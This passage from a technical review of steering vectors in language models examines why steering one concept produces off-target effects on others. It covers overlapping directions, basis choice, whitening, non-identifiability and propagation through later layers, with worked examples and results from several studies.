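4. Steer with each of the 16 vectors and have a language model describe how the replies change. Keep the vectors whose descriptions are relevant, hold up on new prompts and do not duplicate one another.

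The experiments applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at two layers each. One contrast set biomedical answers against general ones, and the other set unsafe replies against safe ones. Between two and seven vectors remained in each case. At the later layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the biomedical contrast split into cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings, and diseases and their complications. The unsafe contrast split into topics such as hacking, explosives and disinformation, plus a component for refusing requests, which worked against the others.

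Hiramatsu and colleagues tested whether the parts were purer than the original vectors. They steered replies to 128 instructions, had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each reply, and measured how similar the names were to one another. The average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the original biomedical vectors and 0.33 to 0.46 for the parts. The parts also scored higher in three of the four unsafe cases. In the fourth, the original vector was already mostly about cyberattacks. Part of the gain comes from the filtering in step 4, since randomly chosen differences also became more consistent after the same filter.

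A composite vector overlaps with the vector for each concept it contains. For example, a biomedical vector with a component for research findings should shift a readout for citing evidence. Hiramatsu and colleagues did not measure such a pair. Their contrasts were broad. Biomedical abstracts differ from everyday instructions in many ways, so it would have been surprising if contrasting them had isolated a single concept. Narrower contrasts may well produce vectors that mix fewer concepts.

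The split also depends on the method. When Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, a standard method that divides a set of vectors into orthogonal patterns, the parts were about as consistent but had partly different meanings. At the later layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder split the unsafe contrast into disruption, manipulation, hacking and explosives, while singular value decomposition yielded a single usable vector, for the word "online". Language models did all the naming and scoring, with no human labels to check them against. Hiramatsu and colleagues claim only that the autoencoder's parts have distinguishable effects on the text, not that they are orthogonal, so some overlap may remain after the split.

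### Concepts that go together in human text

Better contrast texts would not help if the model itself represents two concepts with overlapping directions, perhaps because the concepts tend to occur together in its training text. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers this explanation for the overlap among ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait. To build them, the researchers had a model answer the same questions under instructions to show a trait and under instructions to suppress it, so the contrasting answers did not differ in topic.

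Several of the vectors overlapped strongly all the same. The cosine was 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and 0.60 between "nervous" and "careless". Feng and colleagues attribute these values to stereotypes in the training text, where calm people are often reliable and outgoing people are often impulsive. (They also describe the ten vectors as approximately orthogonal, which is hard to square with a cosine of 0.75.)

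The explanation is plausible, but it is based on intuition, not on counts of how often the traits occur together. A chat model's default manner could produce much the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, the unsteered replies already scored 96 for calm and 94 for dependable, but only 13 for nervous and 3 for careless. Instructions to be nervous and to be careless both push the model away from its usual manner. This shift would be another unintended difference between the contrast texts, and it would appear in both vectors.

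Comparing the two personality studies gives a little evidence that at least some of the overlap comes from how each study built its vectors. Both studies link anxiety with carelessness, and Bhandari and colleagues found a cosine of −0.41 between neuroticism and conscientiousness. Their results differ for extraversion. If outgoing text tended to be careless, extraversion and conscientiousness should point in clearly opposite directions, but Bhandari and colleagues found them almost orthogonal (0.04). The studies built their vectors differently and may have used different models, but a stereotype common in human writing should appear in both anyway.

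### More concepts than dimensions

A third cause of overlap would apply to any model, however good its data. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a space with d dimensions can hold at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so if a model represents more than d independent concepts, some of their directions must overlap. They illustrate this with three concepts along the three axes of ordinary space. Each can change without changing the others, but if the space is flattened into a plane, the three directions cannot all stay at right angles.

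In a plane, the forced overlap is large. Three lines are as far apart as possible at angles of 60 degrees, where the cosines are 0.5 in size. The general case is less dramatic. For n vectors of length one in d dimensions, the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix add up to n, and at most d of them are not zero. The squared entries of the matrix add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which cannot be smaller than n²/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives

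average squared cosine ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

For three vectors in two dimensions, the minimum average squared cosine is 1/4, which again corresponds to a cosine of 0.5. For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the minimum typical cosine is 0.016, the same as for random vectors, and adding more concepts never raises this minimum above 1/√d. Gao and colleagues are right that some overlap is unavoidable if concepts outnumber dimensions. But crowding by itself only requires a leak of one or two percent between a typical pair of concepts, which none of the studies described so far could detect. Related concepts may be much closer together in a model than crowding requires. Crowding permits that extra overlap but doesn't explain why those particular concepts are close.

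The second part of their argument does not depend on large cosines. They assume that the difference between two activations is a sum of contributions from many concepts. When there are more concept directions than dimensions, different mixtures can add up to the same vector. In the two-vector example, add a third concept with v_C = (0.6, −0.8). Then v_B + v_C = (1.2, 0), which is also 1.2 times v_A. A researcher who finds this vector cannot tell whether it contains only A or equal parts of B and C. This ambiguity may be one reason why the autoencoder and singular value decomposition found different parts in the same data. Each method selects one mixture out of many by adding an assumption, which is few parts at a time for the autoencoder and orthogonal parts for singular value decomposition.

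The cylinder in the name describes the region around a single text's activation. Its axis runs from that activation to the activation of a fluent text that shows the target concept. Each concept's contribution has a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts cancel out, as the second coordinates of v_B and v_C do. A steering vector averaged over many texts will usually deviate slightly from the axis of any particular text. The deviation may favour the target concept or its competitors, and the researcher cannot know which in advance because the mixture is ambiguous.

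Gao and colleagues tested consequences of this hypothesis on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. When they shrank the part of the steering vector at right angles to the axis, the target concept needed more strength to appear, and the text stayed coherent for longer. Texts with similar axes did not respond at similar strengths (a correlation of −0.03). Both results fit the hypothesis, but they concern only when the target concept appears and when the text breaks down. The lack of correlation could also have other causes, including noise and the effects of later layers. Gao and colleagues present the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that cannot be verified directly.

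### What the overlap explanation predicts

If overlap at the steered layer fully explains side effects, they should grow linearly with steering strength and add up when several vectors are applied together. Feng and colleagues' ratings allow a small test of both predictions. Steering towards "nervous" at strength 1 raised the nervous score by 33 points and the careless score by 7.7. At strength 2, the increases were 84 and 15.4. The side effect exactly doubled, but the intended effect more than doubled, so the ratio between them fell from 0.24 to 0.18. Some departure from linearity is expected on a scale bounded at 0 and 100. The ratings fit the second prediction better. Steering towards "inventive" alone raised the careless score by 0.7, and applying both vectors raised it from 2.8 to 11.2, an increase of 8.4 that exactly matches the sum of the separate effects. However, this is a single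 combination, and nearly all of the side effect came from the "nervous" vector.

The explanation also predicts that each effect is proportional to the cosine between the two vectors. Effects should therefore be symmetric, with one unit of A changing B as much as one unit of B changes A. This is exactly true for projections onto unit vectors. When a judge scores the behaviours, the two effects may differ in size because the judge is more sensitive to some behaviours than to others, but they should still have the same sign as long as the judge's score rises with the projection. Yet some of the pairs that Ong and colleagues measured have effects with opposite signs. Overlap at the steered layer cannot fully explain those pairs, and how well cosines predict measured effects in general depends on what later layers do with the vector.

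If overlap causes the off-target effects, they should vanish when the vectors are made orthogonal. In the two-vector example, subtracting from v_A its component along v_B leaves (0.64, −0.48), which becomes (0.8, −0.6) when rescaled to length one. Adding one unit of this new vector changes the projection on v_B by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. It raises the projection on v_A by 0.8 instead of 1, so some of the intended effect is lost. If a judge's rating of B still changes under the new vector, then either v_B represented concept B poorly or the change arose after the steered layer.

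## Is the effect an artifact of the chosen basis?

In the two-vector example, steering concept A moved the readout of concept B by 0.6 because B's vector was (0.6, 0.8). A different vector for B would have changed that number. Off-target effects might therefore be basis artifacts, which exist only because of the vectors or readouts researchers chose to represent the concepts.

The answer depends on whether one changes the coordinates, the readout or the steering vectors. Rewriting the activations in other coordinates can make the steering vectors look perpendicular, but it cannot remove an off-target effect. A new readout can remove the effect from the measurements, but it does not change the text. New steering vectors could remove the effect from the text as well, but no study described so far has tested this on prompts, strengths and readouts that were not used to choose the vectors. These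 distinctions are a way to sort the evidence, not positions that particular researchers have defended.

### Changing the coordinates

Suppose we multiply every activation h by an invertible matrix L and adjust the next layer to undo the multiplication. The model's output stays the same. The steering vector v becomes Lv, because L(h + v) = Lh + Lv.

Readouts follow a different rule. A readout r gives a text the score r·h, and its replacement r′ has to give the same text the same score, so r′·(Lh) = r·h for every h. The solution is r′ = L⁻ᵀr, where L⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of L. Steering then moves the readout by

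(L⁻ᵀr)·(Lv) = rᵀL⁻¹Lv = r·v,

which is the same amount as before.

The cosine between two steering vectors, however, can change with the basis. If v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0.6, 0.8), and the change of basis L has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), then Lv_A = (1, 0) and Lv_B = (0, 1), so the cosine falls from 0.6 to 0. The readout r = v_B transforms by the inverse transpose of L and becomes (0.6, 1), so its inner product with the new steering vector (1, 0) is still 0.6.

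A researcher who changes coordinates can switch readouts without noticing, which makes the off-target effect look like an artifact of the basis. In the new coordinates, the researcher might read concept B by projecting onto its new steering vector, (0, 1). Steering A would then leave B at exactly zero, but only because the readout has changed. In the old coordinates, the new readout is (0, 1.25), while the original was (0.6, 0.8).

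Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, derive the same two rules and conclude that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object. Both are lists of the same length, so researchers routinely compare them by cosine or add a probe's weights to the activations. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting a probe into a steering vector works in all coordinates, so one has to choose an inner product first. Cosines stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling.

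Some of the coordinates in a real model are arbitrary. In attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, the model takes inner products of "query" and "key" vectors. Stretching all the keys along one direction and shrinking all the queries along it by the same factor leaves these products unchanged but can change the cosine between two keys, so that cosine is not a property of the function the model computes. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so cosines there may still be meaningful. Most language models also rescale each activation by its overall size before a layer uses it. A general matrix L would change that size, so the rescaling step would have to be rewritten too. The original coordinates of the residual stream are therefore arguably special.

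One could also object that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they ask for evidence that the geometry is stable across training runs before anyone draws general conclusions from it. The objection changes little for off-target effects, because even if the cosine of 0.6 is a real fact about the model, a change of coordinates that makes it 0 does not alter what steering does.

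### Whitening and the causal inner product

If cosines depend on the coordinates, one can look for coordinates in which they are meaningful. A standard proposal is whitening, which multiplies vectors by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This makes the activations vary equally in every direction. After whitening, the inner product of two vectors u and w becomes uᵀΣ⁻¹w.

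Whitening works well when the two concepts vary independently across texts. Suppose activations in the example are mixtures x_A·v_A + x_B·v_B, where the degrees x_A and x_B are independent and each has variance 1. Then Σ has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and v_AᵀΣ⁻¹v_B = 0, so the whitened vectors are perpendicular. But if x_A and x_B had a correlation of 0.5 in the sample of texts, the whitened vectors would have a cosine of −0.5, even with the same model and the same original vectors.

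Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, based their geometry on the model's vocabulary instead. A model computes each token's logit as the inner product of the last activation with that token's unembedding vector. They looked for a causal inner product, under which two concepts are perpendicular whenever either can change without the other, such as the language of a text and the gender of the person it describes. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) gives it as uᵀΣ⁻¹w, where Σ now describes the spread of the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues can use it to build both probes and steering vectors from pairs of words that differ in one concept.

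That formula applies to directions among the unembedding vectors. For differences between activations, Σ replaces its inverse, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) multiplies them by Σ^(1/2). This follows the same two transformation rules: activations are multiplied by Σ^(1/2) and unembedding vectors by Σ^(−1/2), so each logit stays the same. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that any paired transformation of this kind leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so we can't use them to determine which geometry is right. The causal inner product is justified instead by the assumption that freely separable concepts should be perpendicular.

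This makes perpendicular vectors weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality found in this line of work appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Yao and colleagues cite two reasons from that critique: directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular anyway, and whitening can itself produce orthogonality. As an extreme example of the second, whitening a set of linearly independent steering vectors with the matrix VVᵀ, built from those same vectors, always makes them exactly perpendicular, whatever they represent.

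### Changing the readout

The readout (0, 1.25) from the coordinate example is the dual vector of v_B, so its inner product is 1 with v_B and 0 with v_A. Steering A therefore doesn't change this readout of B. Choosing this readout doesn't change the steered activation or the text the model generates.

Which of the two readouts is right depends on how the model uses the activation, which can't be determined from the two steering vectors alone. If the activation is a mixture x_A·v_A + x_B·v_B, the dual vector returns x_B exactly, while projection onto v_B returns 0.6x_A + x_B. The extra 0.6x_A is cross-talk, and an effect that appears only in the projection is an artifact of the basis. If, instead, B is caution and later layers make the text more cautious whenever the activation moves along (0.6, 0.8), then steering A makes the text more cautious, and the dual vector misses this real effect.

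Dual readouts also depend on which other concepts are in the set. If we add v_C = (0.6, −0.8) to the example, no readout in the plane can return 1 for B and 0 for both A and C. With more dimensions such a readout usually exists, but B's readout still changes whenever we add a concept that overlaps with it. The readout also becomes noisier as the overlap between concepts grows. For two unit vectors with cosine c, the dual vector has length 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6 and 3.2 for a cosine of 0.95. The readout multiplies random variation along the dual vector's direction by this length.

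A judge's rating of the text involves no projection or coordinates, so the choice of coordinates can't explain the significant changes that Ong and colleagues found in 33–50% of pairs when they compared ratings of steered replies. Using a dual vector wouldn't alter those ratings either. Of the changes considered here, only different steering vectors would have given the judge different text to rate. The judge may still be a poor readout for other reasons, as its weak agreement with the human ratings suggests.

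### Detecting a concept and steering it

In Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, the direction that best detected a concept was usually not the one that best steered the model, so the choice of readout matters more than it would if one direction did both. They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. The best directions reached 0.96–0.98, and the difference of means only 0.60–0.89.

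The ranking was different for steering. For truthfulness, the best detector moved the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did, when both disturbed neutral text equally. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means (0.99 to 1.11 times the effect). The gap between detecting and steering therefore depends on the concept, and a type of probe that steers well for one concept may steer poorly for another.

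Sadeghi and Becker also used the two transformation rules to transfer steering vectors and probes between models. They fitted linear maps between the activations of three models on neutral text, then applied the forward map to steering vectors and the transpose of the reverse map to probes. Transferred probes achieved 81–91% of the above-chance detection of the receiving model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the model's own vectors, a lower percentage than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Part of that difference may come from measuring probes by AUROC, since probes near the top of its range have little room to differ. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes still did better in 9 of the 12 cases.

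Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found that some vectors that detect a concept very well suppress it when added to the model's activations. They worked with the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in each layer. For each head, they took the difference between the mean outputs on texts with and without a concept, measured how well this vector detected the concept, and then added it at more than 40 strengths. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one vector detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, yet the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as the strength increased.

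Torop and colleagues found such inverted vectors for all 15 combinations of three models and five concepts. They picked out the three strongest for each combination, so this result shows that inverted vectors exist but not how common they are. A second experiment suggests that the vectors are common enough to matter. Inference-Time Intervention, an established method, steers the heads that best detect a concept, all with the same sign. Torop and colleagues reversed the sign for heads whose steering made later heads look as if the concept were absent. This improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

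Adding a vector always raises the projection onto that vector. With an inverted vector, the readout at the steered head therefore rises while the concept declines in the output. Changing the basis cannot fix this, because r·v is the same in every basis. If a projection can have the wrong sign for the steered concept, it may also have the wrong sign for other concepts. However, this finding comes from single heads, and most of the vectors described so far act on the whole residual stream, where a difference of means usually moves its own concept in the intended direction.

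### One concept, many steering vectors

The claim about steering vectors is that a different vector for A would have strengthened A without changing B. This is possible only if a concept has more than one usable vector, and there is good reason to think it does.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives the theoretical argument. For small strengths, steering changes the output logits by approximately aJv, where a is the steering strength, v is the steering vector, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect on the output as v. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show which of these vectors is the one for the concept.

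This also undermines cosines as evidence. If the two example vectors have a third coordinate that later layers ignore, (1, 0, 2) and (0.6, 0.8, −0.3) have the same effects on the output as (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). But the first pair is perpendicular, since its inner product is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Adding ignored coordinates can thus make the Gram matrix diagonal without changing any off-target effect in the output text.

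The experiments are less conclusive than the argument. Venkatesh and Kurapath built vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added random perpendicular vectors and compared the outputs with trait classifiers. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which is negligible by the usual threshold of 0.2. However, the added vectors had length one, which may be short compared with the steering vectors. When the added vectors were as long as the steering vector, they moved the next-token logits 85–105% as much as steering did in Qwen and 54–84% as much in Llama, so they clearly affected the later layers.

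Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each difference of means with the direction in which the activations for the same prompts varied most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32 across pairs, but both vectors led to similar classifier scores. They see this as evidence that very different vectors are equivalent. For the pair with a cosine of −0.54, though, the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the trait much.

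The change in the logits may be the more useful result for understanding off-target effects. Two vectors can have the same effect on the target concept and still produce different output, presumably because they differ in what else they change. So if many vectors raise politeness equally, some may have weaker side effects than the difference-of-means vector, although the experiment did not look for them.

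In an early, informal experiment from 2024, a researcher started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B answer in code, then trained more vectors to produce the same activations eight layers later. Each new vector had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The researcher found roughly 800 such vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space, and they mostly still made the model write code.

A single "code" direction could explain the effect of all 800 vectors. The squared cosines between a fixed direction and any set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 such vectors can have a typical cosine of up to 1/√800, or about 0.035, with that direction. The new vectors had lengths of around 20, which would give each a component of about 0.7 along it. The original vector, of length 7, would have had the same component with a cosine of 0.1. Consistent with this, the new vectors stopped working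 when the researcher shortened them to length 7. Alternatively, they could be unnatural inputs that never arise when the model processes ordinary text. In either case, perpendicular steering vectors can have nearly the same effect, so a cosine of zero does not show that two vectors control different concepts.

### Why a perfect fit proves little

Finding mixtures of steering vectors that make the cross-effect matrix diagonal does not show that those mixtures are the model's true concepts, because such mixtures exist for almost any square matrix. Let M be a square matrix of average linear responses, with one row for each steered concept and one column for each measured concept. If we steer with mixtures whose weights are the rows of a matrix T, the responses become TM. Choosing T = M⁻¹ gives the identity matrix, with every intended effect equal to 1 and every off-target effect equal to 0.

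This works whenever M has an inverse, and a table of random numbers almost always has one. For 52 behaviours, T contains 2,704 free numbers, one for each entry to fit. Mixing the readouts instead also works, since MM⁻¹ is also the identity. The same successful fit could therefore support a claim about steering vectors or about readouts.

Removing an off-target effect on average can still leave it in place on individual prompts. Suppose steering with A's vector raises B's readout by 1.0 on one prompt and by 0.2 on another, while steering with B's vector raises only B's readout, by 1.0 on both. The average off-target effect of A is 0.6, so subtracting 0.6 times B's vector from A's brings the average to zero, and the corrected matrix shows no off-target effect. But B's readout still rises by 0.4 on the first prompt, and it now falls by 0.4 on the second.

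A real test would therefore keep some things out of the fit:

- **Prompts.** The correction has to work on prompts that did not contribute to the averages. Ong and colleagues' data give some reason for optimism. On Gemma-3-4B, effects measured separately for each of the six contexts had a correlation of 0.66 between two halves of the prompts. After Ong and colleagues subtracted each pair's average effect, the correlation of what was left fell to 0.28. Most of what repeats is the average, which a fixed mixture can address, although noise may also hide real differences between contexts.
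- **Strengths.** The slight curvature that Ong and colleagues found could build up when several vectors act together. A straight line failed a statistical test for 12%, 20% and 23% of the prompts in the three models, where chance alone would give 5%.
- **Readouts.** A correction fitted to projections should also lower a judge's ratings of the unwanted behaviour. If it lowers only the projections, it has changed the measurement and little else.

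### Predicting side effects for new behaviours

The closest thing to such a test is to check whether a better geometry or readout predicts the judged effects of behaviours left out of the fit. Ong and colleagues tried to predict their matrix from the cosines between steering vectors, leaving out one behaviour at a time. Plain cosines explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Whitening with the covariance of the activations raised this to 22% and 23% in the Gemma models but lowered it to 16–17% in Qwen. They could tell which version was better only from the measured effects, so a user couldn't have chosen the better one in advance.

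Even this modest success came mainly from a component that all the vectors shared. When Ong and colleagues removed the largest shared component from the vectors in the best version for each model, the explained variance fell to between 0.5% and 3%. Whitened cosines evidently contain very little information about particular pairs.

They also compared each steering vector with a probe trained on unsteered text to detect the measured behaviour, which in effect changes the readout. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured effects. The first number in each cell is for steered behaviours left out of the fit, and the second is for measured behaviours left out. The last row shows how well repeated measurements predict each other, which sets an approximate upper limit on the correlations.

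| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.23 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.21 |
| Steering vector with probe | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Repeated measurement | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.89 |

Probes predicted better than plain cosines in five of the six comparisons, so the choice of readout matters. But they clearly beat whitened cosines in only three, and all the predictions are far below the limit. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the probes, because Ong and colleagues trained them on activations four or five layers after steering, while the calculation assumes that the steering vector reaches those layers unchanged.

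Switching to the whitened or causal inner product would not explain the pairs of concepts whose effects on each other have opposite signs, because both inner products are as symmetric as the plain one. These pairs made up 18–26% of those with significant effects in both directions. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

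Side effects can have opposite signs when the readout vectors differ from the steering vectors. Suppose the steering vectors are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), and the readout vectors are r_A = (1, −0.3) and r_B = (0.3, 1). Steering A raises the readout of B by 0.3, and steering B lowers the readout of A by 0.3, although the steering vectors are perpendicular. Opposite signs are therefore evidence against explaining side effects by the angles between steering vectors, in any coordinates, but not against the claims about readouts or steering vectors.

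None of these predictions tests the claim about steering vectors, because Ong and colleagues never changed the vectors they steered with. As a first test, one could use their existing data to calculate the mixtures from half of the prompts and apply them to the matrix from the other half, without generating new text. If the off-target entries stayed large, any fixed mixture fitted this way would be unlikely to work. If they shrank, one would still have to steer the model with the new vectors, at strengths not used in the fit, and have a judge rate the replies, because the calculation assumes that the combined effect of several vectors is the sum of their separate effects.

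## How do later layers carry a change from one concept to another?

Steering changes the activation at one layer, and every later layer processes that change before the model predicts its next word. Those layers can turn a change along one concept's vector into a change along another's, even when the two vectors are orthogonal. These off-target effects can be asymmetric, so steering concept A can change the readout of concept B even if steering B doesn't change the readout of A.

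### From the steered layer to a later readout

Suppose we add a steering vector v with strength a and measure a second concept several layers later with a readout r. For small strengths, the readout changes by approximately

a · r·(Jv),

where J is the Jacobian of the layers in between. Each entry of J is the change in one coordinate at the later layer per unit of change in one coordinate at the steered layer. If the layers passed the change on unaltered, J would be the identity matrix and the formula would reduce to the projection rule, a(r·v).

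For example, let the vectors for A and B be (1, 0) and (0, 1) at both layers, with the same vectors used for steering and reading. Let J have the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). Adding one unit of A's vector changes the later layer by J(1, 0) = (1, 0.5), so the readout of B rises by 0.5. Adding one unit of B's vector changes the later layer by (0, 1), so the readout of A does not change. The steering vectors are perpendicular, so their Gram matrix predicts no off-target effect in either direction.

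Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is the identity plus the derivative of that output. A single unit that responds to A and adds half as much along B is enough to produce the matrix J above. The Jacobians of successive layers multiply, so two such layers in a row would give the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Steering A would then shift B as much as it shifts A.

We can do the same calculation at the steered layer, because r·(Jv) = (Jᵀr)·v. In the example, B's later readout (0, 1) corresponds to (0.5, 1) at the steered layer, which overlaps with A's steering vector. A researcher who used (0.5, 1) to read B would have found the off-target effect at that layer. We can therefore explain the same numbers either by the later layers or by a poor choice of readout.

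The formula is approximate. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), the terms it leaves out grow with the square of the change in the activation. Doubling the steering strength therefore doubles the predicted effect but roughly quadruples the error. J also depends on the activation, so it can differ from one prompt to the next.

### What happens to the added vector

Measurements confirm that later layers do more than pass the vector along. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), steering rotated the last token's activation by about 12 degrees at the steered layer and by more than 40 degrees at the final layer. If the change were perpendicular to the original activation, it would have grown from about 21% to about 84% of that activation's length. Different steering vectors followed different paths through the layers, but we can't tell from the angles which concepts changed.

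In *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect steering, the changes produced by vectors for 18 concepts also converged, turning steadily towards one shared direction between layers 28 and 41, with little variation between concepts. If ordinary steering has a similar effect, vectors that start out perpendicular could end up with partly the same side effects. This might help explain the terse-to-elaborate axis in Ong and colleagues' matrices. The link is speculative, because the shared direction was the one associated with detecting steering, and convergence alone does not show an effect on behaviours such as initiative.

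*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined vectors trained separately at each layer to improve reasoning. For most layers, steering shifted the final activations in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75. But the early vectors did not appear to work by turning into the later layers' steering vectors. A later layer's steering vector may therefore be a poor readout of an earlier intervention's effect, even for the same concept.

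Later processing can reverse the sign of a change. When Torop and colleagues steered an attention head with one of their inverted vectors, projections mostly fell in later heads that detected the same concept well. In the notation above, r·v was positive at the first head, while r·(Jv) was negative in the later heads. They treat this pattern as a symptom of the reversal and do not claim that it explains the cause.

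One can sometimes predict the effect of steering fairly well while ignoring the later layers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) multiplied steering vectors directly by the matrix that turns the last activation into token scores, which amounts to setting J to the identity. Across three models, the resulting score for the intended token had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the measured change in its probability. The tasks were simple and had one-word answers, such as naming a city's country. In Gemma-2-2B, steering worked on these tasks only near the end of the network and had no effect at the middle layer. Ong and colleagues steered at middle layers and rated whole replies, so their vectors went through much more processing before the readout.

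### When A changes B one way and B changes A the other

Processing in later layers does not by itself make effects asymmetric. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) averages J over many texts and uses it to calculate a vector Jᵀu for each word, where u is the word's output vector and Jᵀu is the direction at the steered layer that raises the word's score most. Steering along the vector for "dog" should change the score for "cat" in proportion to the inner product of the two words' Jᵀu vectors. The predicted side effects again form a Gram matrix, apart from a scaling factor for each vector's length, so the effects of "dog" on "cat" and of "cat" on "dog" must have the same sign.

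The symmetry arises because each word's steering vector is its readout mapped back to the steered layer. A difference-of-means vector may not produce this symmetry, because the later layers may respond to the concept along a direction different from that vector.

In the matrices that Ong and colleagues measured, 39 pairs of behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen2.5-7B have effects that are both significant but opposite in sign. These are the 18–26% of mutually significant pairs mentioned earlier. Few of them look like noise. In a stricter test that required both effects in a pair to hold up, 39 of 39, 89 of 90 and 46 of 53 pairs passed (five pairs in Gemma-3-12B lacked the necessary data). When Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, both signs reappeared in both halves for 95–100% of the pairs. The sizes of the effects are typically at or somewhat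 below the middle of the range for significant effects.

In the pair described earlier, steering for thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering for disclosure reduced thoroughness, possibly because a thorough reply includes caveats, while a reply that opens with doubts may never give a full answer. If so, the effect arises partly as the model continues from the words it has already generated, and not only as one token's activation passes through the layers. The judge's ratings reflect the combined effect of both.

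No symmetric measure of similarity, whitened or not, can correctly predict both effects in a pair with opposite signs, because it has to give them the same sign. If 26% of pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric predictor could still get the sign of one effect right in each of those pairs and of both effects in all the others, for an accuracy of 87%. If 18% do, it could reach 91%. Cosines are therefore incomplete, but asymmetry accounts for only a small part of their poor performance. Even the best variant explained only 23% of the variance in measured effects.

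Opposite signs don't refute a linear account either. An earlier example produced them with perpendicular steering vectors and the readouts (1, −0.3) and (0.3, 1). Linear processing in later layers is enough to create these readouts. If they are the rows of J, the later readouts (1, 0) and (0, 1) become this pair when carried back to the steered layer.

### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

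If the linear account is right, estimates of r and J should predict off-target effects before anyone steers the model. Ong and colleagues tested this in four steps:

1. Collect 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model, have the judge score them on all 67 behaviours, and record the activations at the steered layer and four or five layers later.
2. For each behaviour, fit a probe r that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
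3. Fit a matrix W, the propagation map, that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. Forecast the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j as rⱼ·(Wvᵢ).

W is a substitute for J, but it can differ from J because it describes which earlier and later activations go together in ordinary text, not what happens when someone changes the activation. Ong and colleagues had a couple of thousand replies, too few to determine millions of matrix entries, so they used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The penalty shrinks W along directions that vary little in unsteered text, and a steering vector may lie partly along those directions.

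They left out each steered behaviour in turn and forecast its whole row of effects, then did the same for each measured behaviour and its column. Neither the probes nor the map used steered text. They used the measured effects only to choose the penalty strength, and excluded the effects being forecast from that choice. The main test covered the 42, 37 and 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably in unsteered replies.

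The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured effects for steered behaviours that were left out. The last three rows are for comparison, since those methods require steering the model first.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the propagation map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
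| Probe applied to the true shift | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Readout refitted to steered data | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Repeated measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The propagation map gave better forecasts than plain cosines for every model, both for new steered behaviours and for new measured ones, and its advantage was statistically clear in five of the six comparisons. Against whitened cosines, its advantage was statistically clear in four comparisons, and the two methods were about even in the other two. The forecasts still lack most of the information, though, as the last row shows.

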